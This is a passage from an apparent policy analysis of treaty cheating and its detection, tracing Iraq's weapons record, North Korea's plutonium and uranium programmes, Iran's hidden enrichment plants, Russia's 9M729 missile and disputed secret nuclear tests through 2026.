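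*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts most of this account but argues that it blames Iraqi disorder too much. The main problem, it argues, was that Iraq's opponents never made a believable promise to stop punishing it. Rolf Ekéus, the first head of UNSCOM, said afterwards that politics would have prevented American leaders from lifting the sanctions whatever Iraq did. This criticism is strongest for the years after 1997. Until 1995, Iraq was still hiding a biological weapons programme, and Washington could not have been expected to keep any promise once the programme was discovered.

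A better-known explanation is that Saddam was bluffing, and avoided proving that he had no chemical weapons because he wanted Iran to think he still did. UN inspectors suggested something like this in 1992, and it became a common view after the war. Such a bluff would have made strategic sense, because Iran was the enemy he feared most and he thought chemical weapons had stopped its army before.

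But the idea that Saddam was bluffing does not match what his government did. Iraq repeatedly told the world that it had no weapons. Early in 2002, officials even considered printing their old weapons declarations in the newspapers. The correspondence lists why they decided against it, such as to protect former suppliers and obey rules on spreading weapons knowledge. The only military secrets they worried about concerned ballistic missiles. In private, Saddam told his advisers in 1998 that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw".

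Kamel's defection is the best test of the two explanations. A government that was bluffing Iran would have wanted the doubts to continue, but Iraq handed over its files as soon as it thought its secrets had been exposed. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for the bluff in the captured records. Fear of Iran helps explain why Saddam wanted such weapons, and perhaps some of his early reluctance to disarm in public, but it explains little of what he did after 1995.

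### Was the mistake reasonable?

The CIA noted in a 2006 review that once analysts know someone is an effective deceiver, that knowledge strongly influences everything they conclude afterwards. Ignoring Iraq's record would have been foolish, because its leaders had lied about every weapons programme they had, usually until confronted with proof. Governments across Europe and the Middle East, including some that opposed the war, also suspected that Iraq still had banned weapons.

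Iraq's record justified suspicion, which was a good reason to send inspectors back. It was a much weaker reason to invade once they were there, because even good evidence often produces false alarms. By March 2003 the inspectors had worked for almost four months and had found no stockpiles. The US government's own enrichment experts had rejected the claim about the tubes, and the IAEA had told the Security Council that the Niger documents were not authentic. Blix thought the main open questions could be settled within months. Most UN members opposed the invasion.

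American officials also drew the wrong lesson from the 1990s. Vice President Dick Cheney argued that defectors had often revealed more than inspectors. Defectors had provided vital leads in 1991 and 1995, but in 1991 inspectors on the ground turned a lead into proof and found a programme that satellites and spies had missed. Inspectors were again the better source in 2003, and the defector behind the story of the mobile laboratories had made it up.

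Saddam also misjudged his opponents. He thought the CIA was far better at spying than it was, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. He may therefore never have understood that the Americans believed their own claims about his weapons.

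## North Korea, 1985 to today

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, cheated on it, left it and now has about 60 nuclear warheads. No other country has done this, so North Korea is the strongest evidence that cheating can benefit a country. But it openly expelled international inspectors, then made its first bombs from fuel they had been monitoring. Its secret work on uranium mattered more later, when uranium overtook plutonium as its main bomb material.

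### The missing plutonium

In the early or mid-1980s, American intelligence spotted a small reactor under construction at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang, of a type well suited to making plutonium for weapons. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994), the Soviet Union then pressed North Korea to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in December 1985. The reactor started up the next year. New members had 18 months to accept IAEA safeguards, but North Korea took more than six years.

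In May 1992 North Korea finally declared its nuclear material. It said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods in one operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle purified plutonium.

The wipes showed when the separation had happened. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then works as a clock. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is

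2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

Plutonium separated one, two and three years before mid-1992 would by then have contained about 5, 10 and 16 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The laboratories also compared levels of plutonium-240. The share of this isotope grows the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should match. They did not, which meant that North Korea had processed other rods as well.

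These tests showed that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing. It was at most tens of grams if the extra fuel came from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, but could be kilograms if the fuel came from the Yongbyon reactor. Some estimates ran from 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or two bombs, though Albright warned that they might be high because nobody wanted to guess too low. North Korea said that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, which might have explained some of the results, but not those from the glove boxes.

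American satellite photographs showed two probable waste stores at Yongbyon that North Korea had disguised shortly before the inspections. Workers had buried one and landscaped over it, and had piled soil around the lower floor of the other, a two-storey building. Inspectors visited that building in September 1992 and saw a single storey with no sign of a basement. When they asked to return and take samples from below ground, North Korea refused and called both sites military.

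The IAEA says that by 1 December it had explained its concerns in detail to North Korea's atomic energy minister. Detection therefore took about seven months from the false declaration, or about three years from the first hidden separation.

### The crisis of 1994 and the Agreed Framework

In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded a special inspection of the two sites. The board had the same power in the 1980s but did not use it in Iraq. North Korea responded in March by giving notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice in June, days before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

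In May 1994 North Korea began to unload the Yongbyon reactor, destroying the best remaining evidence of its fuel history. Inspectors wanted to choose a few hundred rods from known positions to check whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, or had replaced an earlier load. North Korea had said that unloading would take two months, but it used a new machine that Western intelligence did not know about and removed almost half the fuel within weeks. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

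The United States sought UN sanctions, but China and Japan opposed them. The IAEA suspended about $250,000 a year in technical aid, and North Korea resigned from the agency. The unloaded fuel held roughly 25 kg of plutonium, enough for four or five bombs. Former president Jimmy Carter feared that sanctions would make war more likely and went to Pyongyang to negotiate. North Korea agreed to a freeze while talks continued.

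The resulting Agreed Framework of October 1994 froze the reactor, the plutonium separation plant and work on two larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium would deliver 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and, by about 2003, build two light-water reactors, which are less suitable for producing bomb material. The two governments also promised to move towards normal relations. North Korea did not have to account for the missing plutonium until much later. In 1998 it was still keeping the IAEA from monitoring liquid waste tanks that could hold critical evidence of its past nuclear activities, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

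The freeze was still valuable. Hecker and Serbin (2021) calculate in *North Korea Hinge Points* that the small reactor could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year, compared with about 276 kg for the two unfinished reactors combined. The smaller of those two was due for completion in 1995. According to an IAEA history held by the United Nations, it would probably have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year, so it could have supplied 35 to 70 from 1996 to 2002. North Korea might not have managed to finish it during the economic collapse of those years. Even so, it was worth leaving one or two possible bombs unexplained to stop the production of many more.

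Critics wondered why a country short of electricity would want nuclear reactors when coal or oil power stations were cheaper and quicker to build. Christopher Lawrence of Georgetown University argues that both sides chose light-water reactors because North Korea could not fuel or run them without Western help. The reactors would have tied the two sides together for decades, which a written promise could not do.

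### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In the late 1990s, American officials suspected that North Korea was hiding a reactor or a plutonium plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellites had photographed tunnels and pipelines there, and the military construction crew that built Yongbyon was doing the work. The amount of excavated soil suggested a very large space.

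North Korea first said it used the site to store food, and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. In March 1999 it accepted help growing potatoes instead, the Arms Control Association reported. It also received 600,000 tons of food aid, worth about $300 million, which the United States insisted was purely humanitarian.

Fourteen Americans spent two days in May 1999 criss-crossing, measuring and filming the tunnels. Almost all the walls were bare rock. The State Department reported no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there (reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Verdict on North Korean Facility*, 1999). This finding countered the objection that North Korea had used months of negotiation to clear the site. A second visit in 2000 confirmed it.

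The suspicion was reasonable but wrong, although critics pointed out that North Korea could still convert the tunnels later. The mistake did little damage because the United States asked to inspect the tunnels before punishing North Korea. William Perry, Clinton's special envoy, arrived in Pyongyang the day after the inspectors left. In October 2000 the two governments pledged to build a new relationship "free from past enmity".

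### The enrichment charge of 2002

North Korea did have a secret programme, but it used uranium. In the 1990s it got help from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear official whose network also supplied other countries. Pakistan's president later admitted that the network had provided 12 to 20 complete centrifuges, along with designs and parts. North Korean specialists also trained at Khan's laboratory.

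The Agreed Framework dealt mainly with plutonium. It covered enrichment indirectly, because North Korea promised to take steps to carry out a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas had agreed not to enrich uranium. A secret enrichment plant would have violated that declaration, as well as safeguards once it handled undeclared uranium.

American officials had received sketchy reports of equipment purchases since the late 1990s. In June 2002 an intelligence estimate mentioned a growing belief that North Korea had at least a research project. New information arrived in July, and by September the agencies had concluded that North Korea was starting production. Lewis, in *North Korea*, cites a *Washington Post* report that the July discovery was an attempt to buy large amounts of high-strength aluminium. That autumn the CIA was misreading Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes.

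In early October, James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang about the programme. The United States said that they admitted to it, but North Korea denied having one. In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could supply two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. The United States and its allies suspended the oil deliveries on 14 November.

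North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It claimed the withdrawal took effect almost immediately, because it had already served nearly all of the notice period in 1993. It restarted the reactor, extracted the plutonium from 8,000 stored fuel rods, and tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, with a yield of about one kiloton.

By then American officials were less sure about the uranium. *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program*, a 2007 Arms Control Association analysis, shows how much their accounts differed. Kelly said in 2006 that North Korea had had "way over a thousand" centrifuges since about 1998, far more than the 12 to 20 that Pakistan acknowledged. His successor, Christopher Hill, said North Korea had bought parts, but Washington did not know how far the program had progressed. In *Did North Korea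 Cheat?*, the journalist Selig Harrison questioned whether there was any credible evidence for the charge.

Harrison's doubts went too far. The intelligence agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had tried to acquire an enrichment capability, but their confidence that the effort was continuing had fallen from high to "at least moderate". Joseph DeTrani, the intelligence official in charge of North Korea, complained that people had misread this change (AFP, *Spy Agency Defends Intelligence On North Korea Nuclear Program*, 2007).

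In November 2010 North Korea settled part of the argument by showing the plant to visitors. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, describes looking down from an observation deck at a hall full of centrifuges. He had expected a few small groups of machines. His hosts said there were 2,000 and that construction had started in April 2009. If the plant worked as they said, it could produce up to 40 kg of bomb-grade uranium a year, enough for about two bombs.

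The enrichment plant was in the middle of the Yongbyon complex, in a building that Hecker had entered in February 2008, when North Korea was gutting it as part of a disarmament deal. No outsider had noticed the new plant, even though North Korea had announced in 2009 that its enrichment work was succeeding. Few cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) start up so quickly, so North Korea had probably practised somewhere else first.

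| American claim in 2002 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea was buying enrichment equipment | Pakistan's admission, and the agencies' continued high confidence | Right |
| It had moved from research to building a production plant | A large plant in 2010, but one built in 2009–10 | Unproven for 2002 |
| The plant could supply two or more bombs a year as soon as mid-decade | No public proof of a plant running at that scale by then | Unproven, probably too early |

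### Who lost more when the deal collapsed

The Bush administration held that North Korea had cheated, so the United States no longer owed it anything. On this view, the United States gave up only a bad deal, because North Korea had been stalling while still receiving oil. Much of the evidence fits this view. During the freeze, North Korea continued secret weapons research and preparations at a test site, and it denied enriching uranium on all six of Hecker's earlier visits.

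The opposite view is that Washington's response to the uranium program led North Korea to resume its plutonium program, which was the faster route to a bomb. Berggruen Institute's *We are teetering on the edge of a hinge point* argues that the uranium would have taken a decade to become a real threat, whereas the plutonium bomb took only a few years. The quantities support this. The stored fuel contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, and Hecker and Serbin think North Korea probably built a bomb within a year of restarting. The uranium plant that visitors saw eight years later could make enough uranium for about two bombs a year.

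Keeping the freeze would therefore probably have delayed the first North Korean bomb by several years. It would not have ended the uranium programme, and the plant at Yongbyon showed how well North Korea could hide such a programme. But the United States could have kept supplying oil while it demanded access to suspect sites, as it had at Kumchang-ri. North Korea had indicated that it wanted to negotiate. The United States had little to lose by trying, though the talks might have failed, since some American officials wanted search rights that several of their former colleagues thought Pyongyang would never accept.

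The United States had not kept all of its promises either. The light-water reactors were so far behind schedule that they could not have met the 2003 target, and promised steps such as opening liaison offices never happened. These failures reduced what North Korea stood to lose by cheating, though they do not excuse its secret purchases, which had begun while the oil was still arriving.

Hecker and Serbin reject the common claim that North Korea has cheated on every agreement it made. They think it pursued diplomacy and weapons together, and gave priority to whichever looked more promising. In 2007 and 2008, for example, it shut down the reactor, blew up the cooling tower and handed over 18,000 pages of records, while continuing to work on centrifuges elsewhere. Their description is fair, but an agreement that stops only the visible part of a weapons programme still leaves the other parties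 at risk.

### The arsenal in 2026

Estimates of the arsenal mostly start from how much bomb material North Korea could have made. The figures up to 2020 in this table are Hecker's, and the latest is from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook.

| Date | Bombs North Korea had material for | Nuclear tests to date |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2008 | 4 to 6 | 1 |
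| 2016 | about 25 | 5 |
| 2020 | about 45 (range 20 to 60) | 6 |
| January 2026 | at least 90 | 6 |

The figure of zero for 2000 is open to dispute. Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* notes that the CIA wavered between saying North Korea already had one or two weapons and saying only that it had enough plutonium to make them.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026. Nearly all are probably ordinary fission bombs, with only a few of the far more powerful thermonuclear type. North Korea's sixth and largest nuclear test, in 2017, had a yield of 200 to 250 kilotons.

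North Korea has more than 100 launchers for the medium-range Nodong missile and about 50 for older short-range Scuds. Kristensen and Korda count four types of North Korean intercontinental missile as operational, and in 2025 the country unveiled a fifth, the Hwasong-20. But there is no public evidence that it has a working warhead for any of them, and none of its submarine-launched missiles appears to be in service.

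In an appendix to the same chapter, the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that North Korea had about 40 kg of plutonium and between 330 and 1,860 kg of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025. The uranium range is wide because nobody outside the country knows how many enrichment plants it has or how well they run.

The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources. In September 2026 it reported a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon and signs that an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had been enriching uranium since January (Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*). Egypt Independent reported that the new Yongbyon building could hold up to 28 cascades. The 2010 plant had six. If the new cascades were the same size and worked equally well, a full building could make nearly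 190 kg of bomb-grade uranium a year.

Construction has continued since then. The exterior of an extension to the older Yongbyon plant was complete by late October, after only about six weeks of work (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026). In December, *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (Zwirko, 2026) reported that a large facility was being built beside the reactor.

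### How much came from secrecy

North Korea's first bombs depended little on hidden material. American satellites had watched the reactor for years, and inspectors had monitored the spent fuel since 1994. North Korea got its plutonium by openly expelling the inspectors. Its secret weapons research during the freeze helped mainly by shortening the time it needed to turn plutonium into a bomb.

If a bomb takes 5 to 6 kg of plutonium, North Korea's 40 kg is enough for only seven or eight, so most of the material for 90 warheads must be uranium. Secrecy protected the uranium programme in its early years, when North Korea still depended on foreign parts and an embargo or an air strike might have stopped it. But most of the programme's growth came after 2010, when the Yongbyon enrichment plant was public knowledge.

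| Activity | Began | Other states learned | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared plutonium separation | 1989 | 1992 | 3 years |
| Buying enrichment equipment | about 1998 | 2002 | 4 years |
| Enrichment on a large scale | unknown | 2010, when North Korea showed it | up to 12 years after the buying began |
| Making plutonium after the freeze | 2003 | Immediately | None |

Better detection would not have been enough, because other states could not agree on a response they were willing to carry out. North Korea held its first nuclear test nearly four years after it expelled the inspectors. The American government had considered military action in 1994, but Seoul is only about 50 km from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. North Korea could have done terrible damage there without nuclear weapons. Iraq had no comparable threat to deter an invasion in 2003.

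China also protected North Korea. It has a defence treaty with North Korea, and its opposition in 1994 helped to block UN sanctions when North Korea had the most to lose. China later voted for sanctions, but it has not been willing to risk the regime's collapse. China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Pyongyang in June 2026 (The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026)). A cheater with weaker forces and no powerful neighbour to protect it could not count on other countries being as patient.

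### Safety at a high price

North Korea gave up a great deal for its bombs. It lost the annual oil deliveries and two promised reactors with a combined output of 2,000 megawatts, and it still has too little electricity. A senior official at Yongbyon told Hecker in 2010 that the unfinished reactors of the 1990s had become "ruined concrete structures and iron scrap". The UN imposed sanctions after the 2006 test, and by the end of 2017 it had banned most of the country's main exports. North Korea still has no peace treaty or normal relations with the United States. Much of its isolation is older than the bomb and partly self-imposed, so not all of its poverty can be attributed to the nuclear programme.

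The sanctions have become less of a threat. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of UN experts that monitored them. By August 2026 the Security Council's sanctions committee had no chair, because members could not agree on who should lead the Council's committees that year (Security Council Report, *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*). A government that can withstand sanctions for 20 years may outlast other countries' willingness to enforce them. Ordinary North Koreans bore most of the hardship, while the leaders who chose the bomb stayed in power.

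Those leaders gained far less than a decisive advantage. The totals in Kristensen and Korda's chapter imply an American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, roughly 60 for every one that North Korea has. Any North Korean nuclear attack would risk the destruction of the regime. The arsenal has not forced American troops out of South Korea, and at the Hanoi summit in 2019 Kim Jong Un could not trade a shutdown of Yongbyon for the sanctions relief he wanted. The arsenal has brought him meetings with an American president and some acceptance. In August 2026 Donald Trump called his good relationship with Kim "a good thing", given North Korea's warheads, but said Iran could not have a nuclear weapon (Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026)).

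North Korea seems to have wanted the bomb mainly for safety from attack. In Nautilus Institute's *Policy Forum 10-055*, Hecker argues that deep security fears dominated the decision to build and keep it, with domestic politics and diplomacy as further reasons. The invasion of Iraq, two months after North Korea left the treaty, can only have strengthened those fears. But it is hard to say how much safety the bombs added, because the United States had already decided against war in 1994, when North Korea had one or two bombs at most and possibly none.

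## Violations and accusations since 2000: Libya, Syria, Iran and Russia

Abdul Qadeer Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Libya and Iran as well as North Korea. Syria built a secret reactor with North Korean help. Libya, Iran and Syria had all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none of the three is known to have made a bomb. Russia already had thousands of nuclear weapons when it secretly developed a missile that a 1987 treaty banned.

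### Libya and Syria

Libya tried to buy a complete nuclear programme. From 1997 Khan's network sold it centrifuges, parts for many more and drawings of a bomb, but Libya's engineers got no further than small tests. In March 2003 Muammar Gaddafi's government opened secret talks with Britain and the United States. That October the two countries arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted to Italy, and in December Gaddafi gave up the programme. Historians disagree about whether the invasion of Iraq or a wish to escape sanctions mattered more to him. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the exposure of Libya and the Khan network prompted new ways to combine trade and shipping data to look for secret purchases. Gaddafi got relief from sanctions, but in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the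 rebels killed him. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own bombs.

In about 2001, Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert that was suited to making plutonium. Israel obtained photographs of the inside in 2007 and bombed the site that September, before the reactor was running, so Syria gained nothing usable from several years of secrecy. It hid chemical weapons more successfully. In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But it kept some of its stock. An international inquiry found the government responsible for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the United States responded by firing cruise missiles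 at one air base. The partial declaration had spared Bashar al-Assad a larger attack in 2013, and he stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

### Iran's hidden enrichment plants

Iran started centrifuge research in 1985, during its war with Iraq, and got designs from Khan's network two years later. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a plant at Natanz, with underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges. Building it in secret was not clearly a violation, because the safeguards rules Iran had accepted required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors then found that Iran had committed violations by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium at a workshop in Tehran and by secretly separating a little plutonium.

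Iran built its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant in a short letter on 21 September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it. Western intelligence had been watching the site for years, and American officials thought Iran wrote only because it had realised it was being watched. Iran had agreed in 2003 to declare new plants as soon as it decided to build them. Iran said it had gone back to the older rule in 2007, but the IAEA replied that Iran could not change the arrangement alone. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for about one bomb a year.

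| Secret activity | Began | Became public | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge research | 1985 | 2002–03 | about 18 |
| Natanz plant | about 2000 | August 2002 | about 2 |
| Fordow plant | 2006 or earlier | September 2009 | at least 3 |

Iran also had an organised project to design a nuclear warhead, which it halted late in 2003. American intelligence reached that conclusion in 2007. The IAEA agreed in 2015, but found that some work had continued until 2009 without going beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills. Such projects are hard to find. As Allison and Herzog explain, a state can design and assemble a weapon in small laboratories, whereas making the nuclear material usually takes large plants, so monitoring concentrates on the material. The exposure of Natanz probably helped to stop the weapons work by bringing inspectors into the country. The American invasion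 of neighbouring Iraq gave Iran another good reason to stop.

### The 2015 deal and two wars

Iran continued to enrich uranium at Natanz, which was now under inspection, and the UN imposed sanctions from 2006. In the 2015 deal with six powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to keep no more than 300 kg of it, and to stop enriching at Fordow for 15 years. Inspectors could also monitor its uranium mills and centrifuge workshops, so a new secret plant would have needed secret sources of uranium and centrifuges.

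The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits openly, and in April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, because natural uranium contains so little uranium-235. By the time uranium reaches 3.67 per cent, a plant has done about 70 per cent of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in bombs. At 60 per cent, it has done about 99 per cent of the work. By June 2025 Iran had roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA counts 42 kg of this material as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

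On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, after years of unanswered questions about uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about. In September Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted.

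American and Iranian negotiators met again in February 2026. Less than 48 hours later, on 28 February, Israel and the United States struck Iran again. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* argues that the Americans were poorly prepared for serious nuclear talks. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the war lasted six weeks, until Pakistan mediated a ceasefire on 8 April, and the two sides had still not reached a final settlement.

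The bombing damaged Iran's plants but also stopped inspectors from seeing what was left. Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it on the 13th, the day the attacks began. The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA report from November 2026 quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network targeted in 2025. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA said that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)). By 19 November inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy reported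 in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

### What secrecy brought Iran, and what exposure cost

Secrecy gave Iran time to learn how to build centrifuges while it still depended on foreign designs and parts. By 2002 it had trained engineers and a half-built plant, and it could defend further enrichment as a legal right. Secrecy helped less at Fordow, because the site became public before Iran had installed any centrifuges there. The mountain above Fordow helped more, because Israel's own bombs could not reach the plant, and it survived until the United States used far heavier ones in 2025.

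The 60 per cent uranium that brought Iran closest to a bomb came from plants that inspectors were visiting. North Korea's plutonium had also been under inspection before it went into bombs, but Iran never built one. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's term "hedging" for Iran's strategy, in which a state develops the ability to make a weapon under the legal cover of a civilian programme and puts off the decision to make one. Hedging gave Iran something to trade for sanctions relief in 2015, but it did not deter an attack in 2025.

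Iran suffered heavy losses over its nuclear programme. Its oil exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013, mainly because of American and European sanctions. A computer virus, Stuxnet, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and assassins killed several nuclear scientists. The June 2025 war killed about 1,000 people in Iran, according to Iranian officials. Not all of this was punishment for cheating. The United States and Iran had been enemies since 1979, and by 2025 the uranium that Iran had declared worried other governments at least as much as anything it might be hiding. Still, after the discovery of the hidden plants at Natanz and Fordow, few of them believed Iran's claim that its programme was peaceful.

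### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whatever warheads they carried. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and checked each other's work through inspections, which ended on schedule in 2001. After that they relied on national technical means.

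The INF Treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, so a country could disguise a forbidden missile as a permitted one. It could test a naval or air-launched missile from land at any range, provided that it used a fixed launcher built only for testing. It could also fire a ground-launched missile from a truck if the missile's range was below 500 km. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said that Russia had used both rules to disguise the 9M729 cruise missile. It first fired the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, so analysts could spot the violation only by working out that both used the same missile.

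Press reports date the missile's first tests to 2008, and the Obama administration raised the matter privately with Moscow in 2013. It publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014 but did not name the missile, and Russia replied that it did not know which one the Americans meant. After the United States named it in 2017, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said it complied with the treaty. In January 2019 the Russian army showed journalists and foreign officers a launcher and a closed missile canister and gave the range as 480 km, which the visitors could not verify by looking at the canister.

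Russia made countercharges, as it had over Krasnoyarsk. The most serious concerned an American missile defence site in Romania, whose launchers resembled the ones that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States said that the land version could not fire them. In February 2019 it gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* notes that 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned. The test used a launcher from the same family as those in Romania. That made the Russian worry look more reasonable, but it did not show that the United States had broken the treaty while it was in force.

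Michael Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk, guesses that Russia cheated instead of withdrawing because its generals wanted to win back what Gorbachev had conceded in 1987, and he compares their cover story to the one about the Krasnoyarsk radar. Schneider, in *Arms Control*, adds that cheating was better for Russia than leaving because the United States went on obeying the treaty. The two explanations are compatible, and later events support Schneider's, since the United States had no missiles of the banned type until after the treaty ended. Schneider's claim that Russia had deployed the missile by 2009 is less convincing, because American officials dated the first operational units to late 2016.

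Western estimates of the 9M729's range go up to about 2,500 km, enough to reach most of Europe from western Russia. Russia could already hit the same targets with missiles launched from ships and aircraft, but the 9M729 is launched from trucks, which are cheaper than ships and easier to hide. By early 2019 Russia had about four battalions with fewer than 100 missiles. General Paul Selva, the second-highest American officer, told senators in 2017 that the deployment gave Russia no advantage in Europe.

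Russia later used the missile in its war against Ukraine, as Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed in October 2025. An unnamed senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that Russia had fired it 23 times since August, and a Ukrainian military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If that distance is correct, the range that Russia gave in 2019 was false. The 23 reported launches are a tiny part of the thousands of missiles that Russia has fired in the war.

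The United States did not begin research on its own ground-launched missile until late 2017. The army's first battery was ready in 2023, ten years after the Obama administration had confronted Moscow. Counting from its first tests, Russia had a head start of about 15 years, but only in a type of missile that the United States could largely do without.

### The charges of secret nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small, but allows experiments that do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. It is not in force because eight states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it. A secret test by China or Russia would break their promises not to test and their duty as signatories not to defeat the treaty's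 purpose, but it would not violate an agreement in force.

The American government said in 2019 that Russia was probably not keeping its promise not to test nuclear weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) concluded that Russia had carried out supercritical tests, which produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, repeated the charge in February 2026 without elaborating (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026)). According to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, the 2025 report did not mention Chinese tests.

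DiNanno's charge against China was new and more specific. On 6 February 2026 he told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and had hidden the test by "decoupling", setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that another official put the seismic magnitude at 2.75. The Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right* adds that American officials claim a yield of 10 tons, measured by a station in Kazakhstan.

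Those two numbers roughly agree. The formula for the old Soviet test site gives about 6 tons for a magnitude of 2.75, though it was made for much larger explosions in different rock. Decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so if there was a nuclear explosion at all, a test that looked like 10 tons might have been 200 to 400 tons.

Other scientists could not confirm that a nuclear test had taken place. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the CTBT's monitoring network, first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with one. On 17 February Floyd (2026) added that it had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 tons at which it can reliably identify a nuclear test. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could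 neither confirm nor refute the charge. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, sets out three possibilities: a test too small for the network to detect, a test that its analysts missed, or no test.

China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026) relied on Floyd's first statement. In his second, Floyd said the network's data alone could not determine the cause of the two events, which leaves the charge unproven but does not clear China. Larger suspected tests are easier to judge, and Floyd has rejected social media claims that two seismic events in Iran in late 2024 were nuclear tests.

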